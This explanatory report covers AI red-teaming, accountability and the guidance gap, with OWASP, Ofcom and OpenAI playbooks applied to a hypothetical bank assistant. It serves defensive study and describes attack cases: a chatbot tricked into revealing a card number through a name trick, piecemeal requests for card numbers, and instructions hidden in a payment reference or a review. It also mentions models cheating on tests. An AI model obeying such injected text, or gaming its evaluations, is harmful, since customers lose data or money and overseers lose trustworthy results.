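# Red-teaming and AI accountability: published guidance, company practice and the evidence

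## What is AI red-teaming, and when does it count as accountability?

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system so that its developers can find and fix its flaws before other people exploit them. An attack can be very simple. In a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student who had never worked with AI before, got a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number. He told it that his name was the credit card number on file, then asked what his name was, and the chatbot replied with the number (Michigan Public, 2023).

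In such an exercise, the red team attacks the system, and the blue team is the people who build or defend it. With language models, attackers usually write prompts and adapt them to the model's responses. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, describes four steps that most exercises share. An organizer gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behavior, and analyzes the evidence so that developers can reduce the problems and test later models. Without that analysis, red-teaming is hard to tell apart from jailbreaking, in which users talk a chatbot out of its restrictions for their own ends.

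### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that a Prussian lieutenant and his son developed in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army taught red-teaming to officers at Fort Leavenworth, who learned to challenge their own side's assumptions and argue for the explanation that nobody favored.

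Computer security had taken up red-teaming by the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began having independent evaluators attack classified systems as intruders would and report the weaknesses they found. Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018 and had it look for offensive or false output as well as security flaws. Three other developers followed in 2022, all before the launch of ChatGPT that November. DeepMind used one language model to write attacks on another, OpenAI engaged experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fee, to provoke harmful replies. In February 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia and Oguine, 2026) described red-teaming as a key way of evaluating generative AI.

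The move to language models changed what testers look for. A security team protects a system from intruders, and everyone can agree on whether one got in. With a chatbot, the output itself can be the harm, and the person harmed may be an ordinary user who isn't trying to attack anything. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues.

The US government's definition takes in this wider territory. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which the Federal Register (2023) printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. Dedicated teams with adversarial methods do most of this work, according to the definition,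 and the flaws they seek include harmful or discriminatory output, behavior that nobody foresaw or wanted, limitations of the system, and risks from its misuse. (The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, to write guidelines for such tests; President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

Security specialists noticed that the order defines red-teaming much more broadly than they do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the definition covers more than security and does not strictly require an attack. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition does not specify which risks an exercise can be expected to catch, who besides the developers should take part and with what resources, or how to document and report the results. They wondered whether red-teaming so described was "the stuff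 of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". A company could satisfy the definition with a month of work by outside specialists or an afternoon of prompting by its own engineers.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Part of the vagueness comes from red-teaming's similarity to other kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models' scores. Red-teamers give up that comparability so they can adapt their questions to a model's replies. At the same DEF CON contest, CyberScoop reported, a tester named Kennedy asked a model for card numbers and was told there were too many 16-digit numbers to produce. He then asked for only those beginning with 4147 and received what looked like a set of Visa numbers. No fixed set of questions would have included that second request, because it depended on the first reply. Instead of a score, red-teamers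 want coverage, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) explains as a comprehensive view of all the harms a system might do. The two methods can overlap, though. Anthropic released 38,961 of its crowdworkers' attacks so that others could test their own models with them, and a stored collection of attacks, run again on each new model, works much like a benchmark.

In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a computer system and measure what an intruder could do through the weaknesses they find. A security red team imitates a realistic adversary and examines the whole organization, including its staff and procedures. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call this imitation the defining feature of red-teaming, and note that a real attacker targets whatever is weakest, whether that is the AI model or the ordinary software around it. Much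 of what AI companies call red-teaming falls short of this standard. Prompting a model and collecting its bad replies is closer to a narrow penetration test than to what a military or security red team does. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. They found that none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation that comes before an attack, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers may leave out steps that testers did take, so the gap in practice could be smaller.

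The difference between red-teaming and an audit matters most for accountability. An audit is an examination by an independent party against stated criteria, and it ends in a judgment, so an external auditor must have no conflict of interest with the organization. A red-teamer works to improve the organization and, as Singh and colleagues explain, needs independence of mind, the ability to think free of the institution's habits. An employee can have that and still be unfit to serve as an external auditor. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. If the warning is right, using red-teaming to hold a company to account has a drawback, because engineers who expect an outsider to judge them by the findings have a reason to keep quiet about weak spots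 they already suspect.

Who does the attacking also varies. In internal red-teaming, a company's own staff test the system. They know how it works and where to look, but familiarity can make them complacent. In external red-teaming, the company invites outsiders, such as physicians who can spot wrong medical advice, often paying them and having them sign confidentiality agreements. In public red-teaming, members of the public attack a system at an organized event such as the one at DEF CON. These events bring in people whose lives and languages the developers do not know, but participants have limited time. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams tended to stay with risks where attacks succeeded easily, and may have left harder ones untested. Programs can also carry out the attacks in any of these settings.

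These labels don't indicate who learns the results. An outside expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to disclose a serious flaw publicly, while a company may publish everything its own staff found.

### What accountability requires

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), developers present red-teaming as proof of their public responsibility and regulators count on it to prevent harm, but the public knows very little about it. Whether red-teaming deserves that trust depends on what accountability means. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower meaning. Under his definition, a person or organization (the actor) is accountable when it must account for its conduct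 to somebody else (the forum), who can question it and judge its answers, and when consequences may follow. A forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, or a single person, such as a superior or a journalist.

Bovens had the officials and agencies of the European Union in mind. His definition carries over to companies without much strain, because it does not require that the forum gave the actor its powers; a court can hold to account people who were never its agents. Applied to a company that tests its own AI system, it comes down to four questions:

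- Who is told?
- Who may question?
- Who judges?
- What follows?

For the first question, Bovens requires an explanation to a specific forum, which excludes propaganda and general information for the public. Openness gives a forum material to examine, but he does not call it accountability unless a particular body examines that material. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, is therefore a first step towards answering this question. The second question depends on whether anyone can go back to the company and ask why a test is missing, and the third on whether someone has the standing to find the company's conduct inadequate.

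Scholars disagree about whether the fourth is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require possible sanctions, because without them an actor only provides information and commits itself to nothing. He then replaces "sanctions" with the milder "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. Damaging publicity can count, and so can a penalty imposed by another body, for example when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case.

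Bovens allows an obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, and gives a voluntary audit as an example, so a company's voluntary testing can still count as accountability. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward and may not be "at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". A company that waits to see its results before deciding whether to publish them has kept that liberty. Bovens also separates accountability from participation. Consulting people gives them a say before a decision but creates no duty to justify the decision to them afterwards. On this view, inviting the public to attack a chatbot is participation, and whether it is also accountability depends on what the company owes the participants afterwards.

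DeepMind's 2022 test shows that testing can be good without addressing any of the four questions. As Singh and colleagues recount, one language model wrote prompts meant to draw offensive replies from a second, and a classifier, a program trained to recognize offensive text, sorted the replies. The researchers found that one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the second model's training data, and they recommended removing it before future training runs. This was good red-teaming because it traced a bad output to a cause that engineers could remove. If DeepMind had kept the result to itself, the engineers could still have deleted the joke, and the next model would have been better. But no outsider would have known of the flaw or had the chance to ask what else was in the data. Nobody independent would have judged the repair, and DeepMind would have faced no consequence for skipping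 it.

DeepMind published a research paper, which gave the public some information, but readers of a paper have no right to an answer from its authors. Bovens accepts a superior as a forum, so engineers who answered to their managers were accountable to the company. This leaves open whether the company is accountable to anyone.

### When red-teaming works

In October 2023, Data & Society, a research institute in New York, published *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues. It was an early attempt to set out the conditions red-teaming must meet to serve accountability. They drew on fieldwork at DEF CON, interviews and earlier research, but did not compare exercises that met the conditions with exercises that did not. The conditions are therefore informed judgments, not measured effects.

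Their first condition is that the flaws be defined well enough for everyone to agree when the red team has found one. A leaked credit card number meets this condition, but "unfairness" does so only if the parties have agreed on a precise definition beforehand. According to the brief, the condition also has a drawback. The DEF CON organizers set their challenges in advance, which ruled out discovering harms that nobody had thought of, and some participants felt that the exercise therefore did not qualify as red-teaming.

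The second condition is that external groups have full access to the system and that the findings are disclosed so others can learn from them. A company that has only its own engineers test the system behind closed doors gives up the public trust that openness might earn. It must also take extra care to include people far enough removed from building the system to see failures its builders would miss.

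Friedler and colleagues also want red-teaming to be part of a wider assessment that includes impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, because a red team learns only about the attacks it tried. A clean result therefore cannot guarantee that the next user's prompt will be harmless, and a company that presents it as a seal of approval is claiming more than the test can support.

The last condition is that, before the exercise starts, the organization should have the staff, plan and authority to deal with what the testers find. If the system is already in use, people it has harmed also need a route to redress. Money and goodwill may not be enough to fix a problem. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for over a decade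 with little progress on robustness. In such cases a company can add layers of protection that make an attack harder, but it cannot honestly report the problem as solved.

On Bovens's account, the brief's conditions partly answer the first two questions, since outsiders with access and published findings can at least ask informed questions. But the conditions give nobody the power to judge the company or impose consequences on it, and Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that even good red-teaming does not fill the gap in regulation. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023), published two months earlier, argued more bluntly that red-teaming "is not a plan" and can support accountability only if laws, regulations and enforcement are in place. Bovens's definition is less strict. A forum with no legal powers could be enough, with damage to the company's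 reputation as the consequence, as long as the company feels bound to give its account even when the results are bad.

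## Why did companies go so long without practical guidance?

By the end of 2022, Microsoft and three other large developers had red-teamed their own AI systems. Yet in December 2024, researchers, officials and company staff at a workshop on AI testing agreed that there were still no best practices for red-teaming. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, held the workshop and published its conclusions. A company new to red-teaming would have found many calls to do it but little agreed advice on whom to recruit, which harms to look for first, how long to keep going or what to write down at the end.

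Companies lacked practical guidance partly because people meant different things by red-teaming and described it in security terms that fitted AI badly. Companies also kept much of what they learned to themselves, the US government stopped work that might have provided guidance, and the law hindered testing in at least one area. These causes were not equally important. The largest developers already knew a good deal about testing by 2023, so the field mainly lacked someone with a reason to collect and publish that knowledge.

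### One word for many activities

The disagreement over meaning is the best documented of these causes. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied it in 2024. They read public reports on six red-teaming exercises, surveyed 104 research papers, and analyzed the comments that companies, campaign groups and private citizens had sent to NIST about its duties under President Biden's executive order.

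The six exercises were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the contest at DEF CON. They had little in common besides being called red-teaming. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Some organizers tested once, and others used a first round to decide what to test next. Two of the reports mention six or seven months of testing before release, whereas crowdworkers and contest participants had between 30 and 50 minutes for a task.

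The research was just as varied. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that everyone recognizes, such as leaking private data. Another 14 covered both, and two left the harms to be defined from scratch. People wrote or collected the attacks by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI in 42. Another 14 used programs that repeatedly alter a prompt until the defenses fail, and 28 targeted a particular part of the system, such as its training data. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, and others assumed one who can tamper with the training data or run a private copy of the model. Advice written for the first threat is not much use against the second.

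Companies' comments to NIST show that they too felt the lack of a definition. Even firms that had already red-teamed generative AI asked for concrete guidance. Google complained that people often use "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for safety testing, and the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, wanted definitions that would apply worldwide. OpenAI, Mozilla and others urged NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole product around it. OpenAI said it red-teams ChatGPT again when it changes the interface, even if the underlying model stays the same.

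With no common definition, there was no standard for reporting either. Organizers in only three of the six cases published specific examples of the harmful behavior they had found, and only one of the three released its full set of attacks. Every exercise turned up problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Companies often did not report what they had changed in response, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes were adequate.

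From this evidence Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Their criticism is limited to the use of red-teaming to reassure regulators, and they allow that companies may be testing effectively in private. They found their cases by searching news stories and public reports, and they concede that they lacked full insight into what industry does. A company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would look the same to them as one that barely tested. They also noticed that in every case red-teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which suggests that the testing was not only for show.

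Confusion over what red-teaming means probably explains only part of the lack of guidance. It makes a universal manual difficult, but a guide to testing for undisputed harms, such as leaked card numbers, could have come early. A company also doesn't need anyone's agreement to write down its own procedure. The lack of guidance may itself have prolonged the confusion, because a few detailed public accounts of good exercises would have given people something to agree on. Feffer and colleagues made a start by drafting a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test.

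### The name without the manual

According to CSET, the terms that AI developers borrowed from computer security fit chatbots poorly. It is unclear what it means to "break" a model, or which of its bad replies should count as vulnerabilities. Many people also say "red-teaming" when they mean capability elicitation, which is testing a model to learn what it can do. Some red-teamers dispute that the practice has to be adversarial.

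Organizations also red-team for different purposes, and one manual would hardly serve them all. A developer with a commercial chatbot mostly wants to keep it from producing false or banned content, while a national security agency wants to know whether the same chatbot could help somebody make a chemical weapon.

Some of the improvements CSET suggested after the workshop are very basic. To find out whether a model's guardrails work, testers could run the same exercise on a version without guardrails and compare the results. They could also measure how much they have to alter a prompt to get past the defenses of successive versions. Medical researchers have long compared treated patients with untreated ones, but in early 2025 CSET was still suggesting the equivalent step for red-teaming.

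Majumdar and colleagues made a different criticism in July 2025, that AI developers had borrowed the name but ignored the decades of experience behind it. Security testers already had MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the methods real attackers use, and routines for continuous monitoring and incident response. NIST's own catalog of security controls has an entry on red-team exercises. They think a large share of what AI companies call red-teaming could follow these models, and that much of it could run automatically. They also think companies start too late. A red team in the older sense would ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, whereas most AI red teams receive a finished model and try to make it misbehave.

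Practitioners make this argument, but they did not survey companies to find out how many had neglected security practice. Sinha and colleagues' comparison of published papers is consistent with it, since no AI study they compared reported a preparatory stage. Google is a counterexample. It told NIST that its AI red team had built on the methods of its older security red team, and it asked NIST to bring cybersecurity norms into the new guidelines. Majumdar and colleagues themselves concede that those norms may not transfer fully, because AI systems behave probabilistically and much depends on the people who use them. A flaw in ordinary software usually remains until somebody fixes it, but a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and security manuals don't specify how many attempts are enough.

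Companies could have learned a good deal of procedure from security practice, such as how to plan an exercise, record a flaw and check that a repair has worked. They would have learned less about what counts as a harmful reply. The neglect of security practice explains why newcomers started from scratch, but not why companies like Google and Microsoft, which had both security and AI red teams, published so little for them to read.

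### Reasons not to publish

Companies had some good reasons to say little about their red-teaming. Revealing how they look for weaknesses may help attackers find the ones they missed, and testing records can contain proprietary data. CSET accepted both reasons and added that norms take time to form in a young field. Anthropic withheld details of its national security tests because it considered them too sensitive, though it began piloting a way to share them with the relevant parties.

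Google went further in its comment to NIST, which Feffer and colleagues summarize. It suggested that companies need not publish many of the vulnerabilities they find unless users must act to protect themselves, or someone has already exploited the flaw and harmed users or customers. It also wanted developers to have time to fix problems before reporting them. This is sensible for a single flaw, since publishing a working attack before the repair puts users at risk.

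A practical guide, however, doesn't need to include working attacks. It needs to explain how many people took part, what they knew, how long they had, what the exercise cost and which risks they didn't test. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined came with a complete account of its costs, so outside groups couldn't tell whether they could afford a similar test. Fear of misuse can't explain that omission, because cost figures would be of little use to an attacker. A more likely reason is commercial, since a developer that has spent half a year learning how to test a model would help its rivals by publishing what it learned. Critics could also use a frank account to see what the testers had skipped.

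Companies did share some things. Anthropic, for example, released its crowdworkers' attacks. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a white paper on a workshop held that February, records others. One industry panelist described report templates and a way to begin an evaluation with three lines of code. Another presented PyRIT, a free Microsoft program that helps testers attack generative AI systems. These tools are useful, but they leave the harder decisions to the user, such as which of a system's replies matter and who in the company must act on them.

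Guidance also creates expectations, which may be why companies asked for it but resisted parts of it. Google wanted NIST's guidelines to be "flexible" and to require or recommend external red-teaming only where necessary and technologically feasible, but it did not explain how to assess feasibility. Intel preferred to start with technical experts and professional red-teamers and bring in other specialists as needed, partly to control costs. Civil society groups, by contrast, often urged NIST to involve outsiders throughout a system's life. A detailed official guide would have had to choose between these positions.

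Most companies stood to gain from shared guidance, but each had reasons to let someone else write it. Meta asked NIST to collect examples of good red-teaming. At the CSET workshop, participants from companies, universities and government all wanted more openness, and CSET recommended that a reputable standards body such as NIST gather and publish best practices. A public agency was the obvious choice because it had no products of its own to sell.

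### NIST's unfinished work

In October 2023, Biden's order instructed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. NIST asked the public for comments that December. In February 2024, the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations to support NIST's new US AI Safety Institute. The department assigned the consortium's subcommittees to work on red-teaming guidelines, among other tasks.

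The Carnegie Mellon workshop was held the same month to help NIST with this work. Elham Tabassi, the institute's new chief technology officer, explained NIST's duties, and staff from Microsoft, Hugging Face, Google DeepMind and OpenAI joined academics on the panels. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants wanted a working definition of red-teaming, standards for doing it, and tests of whole systems as well as models. Panelists also proposed a central body for reporting AI flaws, modeled on the emergency response teams that handle computer security incidents. This agreement is not fully independent of the study by Feffer and colleagues, because co-author Hoda Heidari presented the study's findings at the start of the day and another co-author, Zachary Lipton, sat on the industry panel. Even so, the CSET participants who met ten months later at a different university reported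 that best practices still did not exist.

By January 2025, NIST had published final reports under the order on generative AI, secure software, AI standards and synthetic content (NIST, 2025). Its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, which bears closely on red-teaming, was still a public draft. President Trump revoked the order that month, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

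Companies also lost a practical example at about the same time. In spring 2024 NIST launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a program to study how AI systems behave in real use. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) lists red-teaming as one of its methods. That autumn Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran a red-teaming exercise for the program. It began online and continued in person in late October alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. Around 40 researchers spent two days there attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells an August 2025 WIRED account.

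The report on the exercise was never published. One of the participants confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), on a Williams College website, and wrote that the group had documented the vulnerabilities and the attacks it used. The participant noted that it was January 2025 at the time and told readers to "draw your own conclusions". The Decoder reports that political pressure was the reason. The timing is consistent with that, but also with an agency putting work aside while it waited for new instructions. In October 2025, a year after the event, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* discussed the design and findings of the exercise at CAMLIS, but described the government partner only as "undisclosed". An official report on the methods and results of such a large exercise would have been close to what Meta had asked NIST to provide.

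According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since concentrated on particular security problems. It has tested how easily attackers can hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. NIST reports that CAISI found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* also covers red-teaming competitions and how models cheat on tests. In early 2026 NIST published a document on the statistics of AI evaluation, but ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes it as guidance for benchmarks.

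These publications can help a specialist design a better test, but none is a general guide to running a red-team exercise. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI has also asked industry how it secures AI agents and measures their security, in order to develop guidelines and best practices. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent requests in the March 2026 replies included standardized evaluation and a risk profile written specifically for agents. More than two years after the first request for comments, companies and other groups were again asking NIST what a proper test consists of.

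The interruption prolonged the lack of guidance but didn't cause it. Developers had been red-teaming language models since 2022, and NIST had no instruction to write guidelines until late 2023. The interruption then held back NIST, which companies and outside researchers had both asked for guidance.

### When the test itself is a crime

For some harms, the obstacle was criminal law. The usual way to test whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children is to try to make it do so, but a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which the Home Office wrote for Parliament in November, acknowledged that the law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without the subject's consent. Developers therefore could not find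 out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

Most companies fell back on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement by the British government's AI Security Institute. Child protection groups were in the same position. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers could commit an offense by inadvertently producing a criminal image. Nobody could responsibly publish step-by-step instructions for such a test while a successful result was a crime.

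Parliament has since made an exception possible. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. The section covers people who investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or who test whether it could be used that way. The government may attach conditions to an authorization, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. It may also create offenses, punishable by a fine, for breaking the conditions.

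The section does not itself authorize anyone to run such a test. To have a defense, a company needs both regulations that provide one and an authorization from the Secretary of State. The AI Security Institute expects only a small number of organizations to receive authorization. It has committed to working with the Home Office and outside experts on the conditions for authorization, which are meant to keep the material from leaking and to protect testers' wellbeing. It has also published a protocol with Thorn, a child safety organization, on how developers and the sites that host their models should respond to the results of such tests.

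This barrier explains a small but serious part of the missing guidance. British law on abuse images never prevented a company from explaining how it tests for leaked card numbers or bad medical advice. Legal worries do extend somewhat further. Independent researchers also face threats when they test companies' systems, and Google asked NIST for advice on the legal implications of adversarial testing in sensitive areas. Under the new power, companies still decide whether to test. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, supports the change but wants testing to be mandatory, as The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* reports.

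## What do the published playbooks tell a company to do?

By the summer of 2026, a company could choose from several published playbooks, which are step-by-step guides to running a red-teaming exercise. They set out broadly the same order of work, from choosing a target to fixing the flaws and testing again. They differ more on how good the results must be and who should see them.

Suppose a bank is about to launch a customer-service assistant. The bank licenses a language model from a developer, writes standing instructions for it, and connects it to customers' account records, help pages and the payments system. A customer can ask the assistant to explain a charge, block a lost card or transfer money. Because it takes actions as well as writing replies, the assistant is an agent, and a successful attack could cost someone their savings.

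### Who wrote the guides

None of the main guides is specific to banking. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) deals with harmful content on social media and search services, which Ofcom regulates under Britain's Online Safety Act. Before writing it, Ofcom's staff interviewed experts, talked to firms and took part in real exercises. The guide is a discussion paper that no firm has to follow, but Ofcom may later recommend red-teaming in its codes of practice.

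In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain how OpenAI, their own company, invites outside experts to test its models. They list greater public trust among the benefits.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is the playbook that best fits the bank. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation for software security, and it wrote the guide for engineers, security staff, risk managers and business leaders. Companies that build or test AI systems support the project behind the guide. In January 2025 they included Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, which organizes red-teaming for clients. OWASP describes the project as vendor-neutral and says sponsors get no special role in governing it. In September 2026 it announced more sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI, and an expanded directory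 of AI security products that covers red-teaming (OWASP, 2026).

In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry association that works against the sexual exploitation of children online, advises readers not to judge companies by how many failures they report. Those companies include the association's own members. Many of the questions listed by Feffer and colleagues, who are academics, concern details that companies' public accounts had left out.

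People who build AI systems know a great deal about testing them, so some conflict of interest is hard to avoid when they help write the guidance. It matters most where a rule would burden the authors' employers or sponsors, as a fixed pass mark or a duty to publish would.

| Guide | Intended user | What is tested | Pass mark | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues (academics) | Anyone planning or judging an exercise | Any generative AI system | None; the team states its own acceptable risk | Not required; the team justifies what it withholds |
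| Ofcom (regulator) | Online services and AI developers | Harmful content | None; firms set their own thresholds | Recommended, as widely as possible |
| Ahmad and colleagues (AI developer) | Developers, evaluators and policymakers | Models and products, by outside experts | None; they call for thresholds set externally | Optional |
| OWASP (nonprofit with industry support) | Security, engineering and risk staff | The whole application, including agents | None; promised for later | Internal reports |
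| Tech Coalition (industry association) | Companies, policymakers and the public | Child safety risks | None; it warns against raw failure counts | Encouraged, with context |

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, issued its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance has published a guide to red-teaming AI agents, with test requirements and example prompts.

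### Scope and threat model

The bank first has to decide what it is testing. OWASP divides an AI application into four layers. The innermost is the model, which testers examine by itself for bias, toxic output and resistance to attack. The second layer is the guardrails and stored documents that shape the model's replies, the third is the rest of the software, and the fourth is the people and business processes that rely on its output.

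Since another company built the model, the bank can examine it only from outside. The developer has probably red-teamed it, but Ofcom found that developers often don't disclose their findings, so the bank has more reason to test its own application. Much of the danger to customers lies outside the model. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of them used weak search permissions to reach sensitive data rather than exploiting the model. OWASP also warns that red-teaming has limited value in an organization without sound software security. If the bank's payments system accepts any transfer the assistant requests, the bank should fix that before it pays anyone to attack the assistant.

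Ahmad and colleagues start from the model, because people can use OpenAI's models for almost anything. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. The bank can skip much of their list of test areas, but the entry on the risks of models that can use tools, for instance to carry out financial transactions, fits its assistant well.

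A red-teaming exercise can be open-ended, to reveal unexpected risks, or targeted at a particular harm. The bank needs both, since it knows it must test for theft but can't list every way a conversation about money might go wrong. Feffer and colleagues would have the bank write down which version it is testing, which safeguards are already in place, and why it gave these flaws priority over others. To explain its priorities honestly, the bank would also have to record what it chose not to test.

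The bank then needs a threat model, a statement of who might misuse the system or be harmed by it, how, and with what resources. Ahmad and colleagues put this as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The threat could be a thief with a stolen password who wants to empty an account, or a customer curious about a neighbor's balance. A fraudster might also attack without ever talking to the assistant. OWASP describes an attacker who puts a malicious link in a review and waits for an AI system to repeat it in a summary. The bank's fraudster could hide an instruction in the reference line of a small payment, and the assistant would read it when the victim asked about recent transactions.

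Some failures happen without an attacker, so Ofcom recommends also testing ordinary use with harmless prompts. It gives the example of Google's AI search feature, which told users that eating rocks can be healthy. At the bank, a customer with two payees named Sam might ask the assistant to "send Sam the usual". OWASP notes that STRIDE, an established method for listing security threats, omits many social harms such as bias, and it asks red teams to consider the view of an affected user as well as an adversary.

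### Testers and access

All five guides call for a mix of skills. Ofcom suggests generalists such as software testers, specialists in the harm under study, and engineers who can automate parts of the work. For the bank, the specialists would include fraud investigators and people who help customers after a scam. Expertise in AI matters less than one might expect. Snap, the social media company, had HackerOne pay hackers for each flaw they found in its AI features. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

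Testers also need to speak customers' languages. OWASP describes a test of a car manufacturer's chatbot meant for Japan. When testers asked in English about legal blood alcohol limits, it gave the rules of English-speaking countries. A bank assistant could make the same mistake about the deadline for disputing a payment, and a team that tested only in the local language would not notice.

The guides differ on how much of this work outsiders should do. OWASP treats external testing as a supplement to a company's own efforts, while Ofcom considers it particularly useful for specialized or high-risk harms and for small firms. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, and the outside experts then refine or widen the list. Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest but can also create a new one, because experts who see a model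 before its release may gain an advantage in their own research or business. Feffer and colleagues want the bank to record how many testers are internal and external, why anyone was left out, and what incentives the testers have.

If the bank hires a specialist firm, it can consult OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, which is meant to help buyers recognize superficial services that only try jailbreaks. Such a service might get the assistant to swear without checking whether it can be tricked into paying a stranger.

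The next decision is which version of the assistant the testers may attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access:

- A model without safeguards reveals what it can do at its worst, but it behaves differently from the product and may be awkward to use.
- A model with some safeguards lets testers check whether it refuses bad requests, at a time when developers can still change it easily.
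- A complete system before release includes the filters around the model, but it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the company applies to real users.
- A released system has everything in place, but by then customers are exposed to whatever the testers find.

The bank would do best to test at several stages. Comparing the assistant with and without its guardrails, as CSET suggested, would show how much protection they add. But only the released version would include the bank's live fraud monitoring, which might stop a theft that the assistant allowed.

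Testers may also receive inside information. In a black-box test, they see only what a customer sees. For a system closely tied to business processes, OWASP thinks it may be more valuable to give testers partial knowledge of the design, or to assume that an attacker has already got in. Feffer and colleagues, by contrast, ask whether the testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary. Seeing the standing instructions of a bank's assistant will help testers find more flaws in a week, but a test that starts with only a stolen password will give the bank a better idea of what a thief could do.

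### Instructions and attacks

Testers need written instructions before the attacks begin. OpenAI's instructions may describe the product and its existing safeguards, explain how to use the test interface, list the priority risks and specify how to record results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets the experts explore freely. For narrower tests, it may set the topics and threat models in advance. OWASP adds rules of engagement, a standard part of security testing, which cover approved tools, data handling, communication and emergency procedures.

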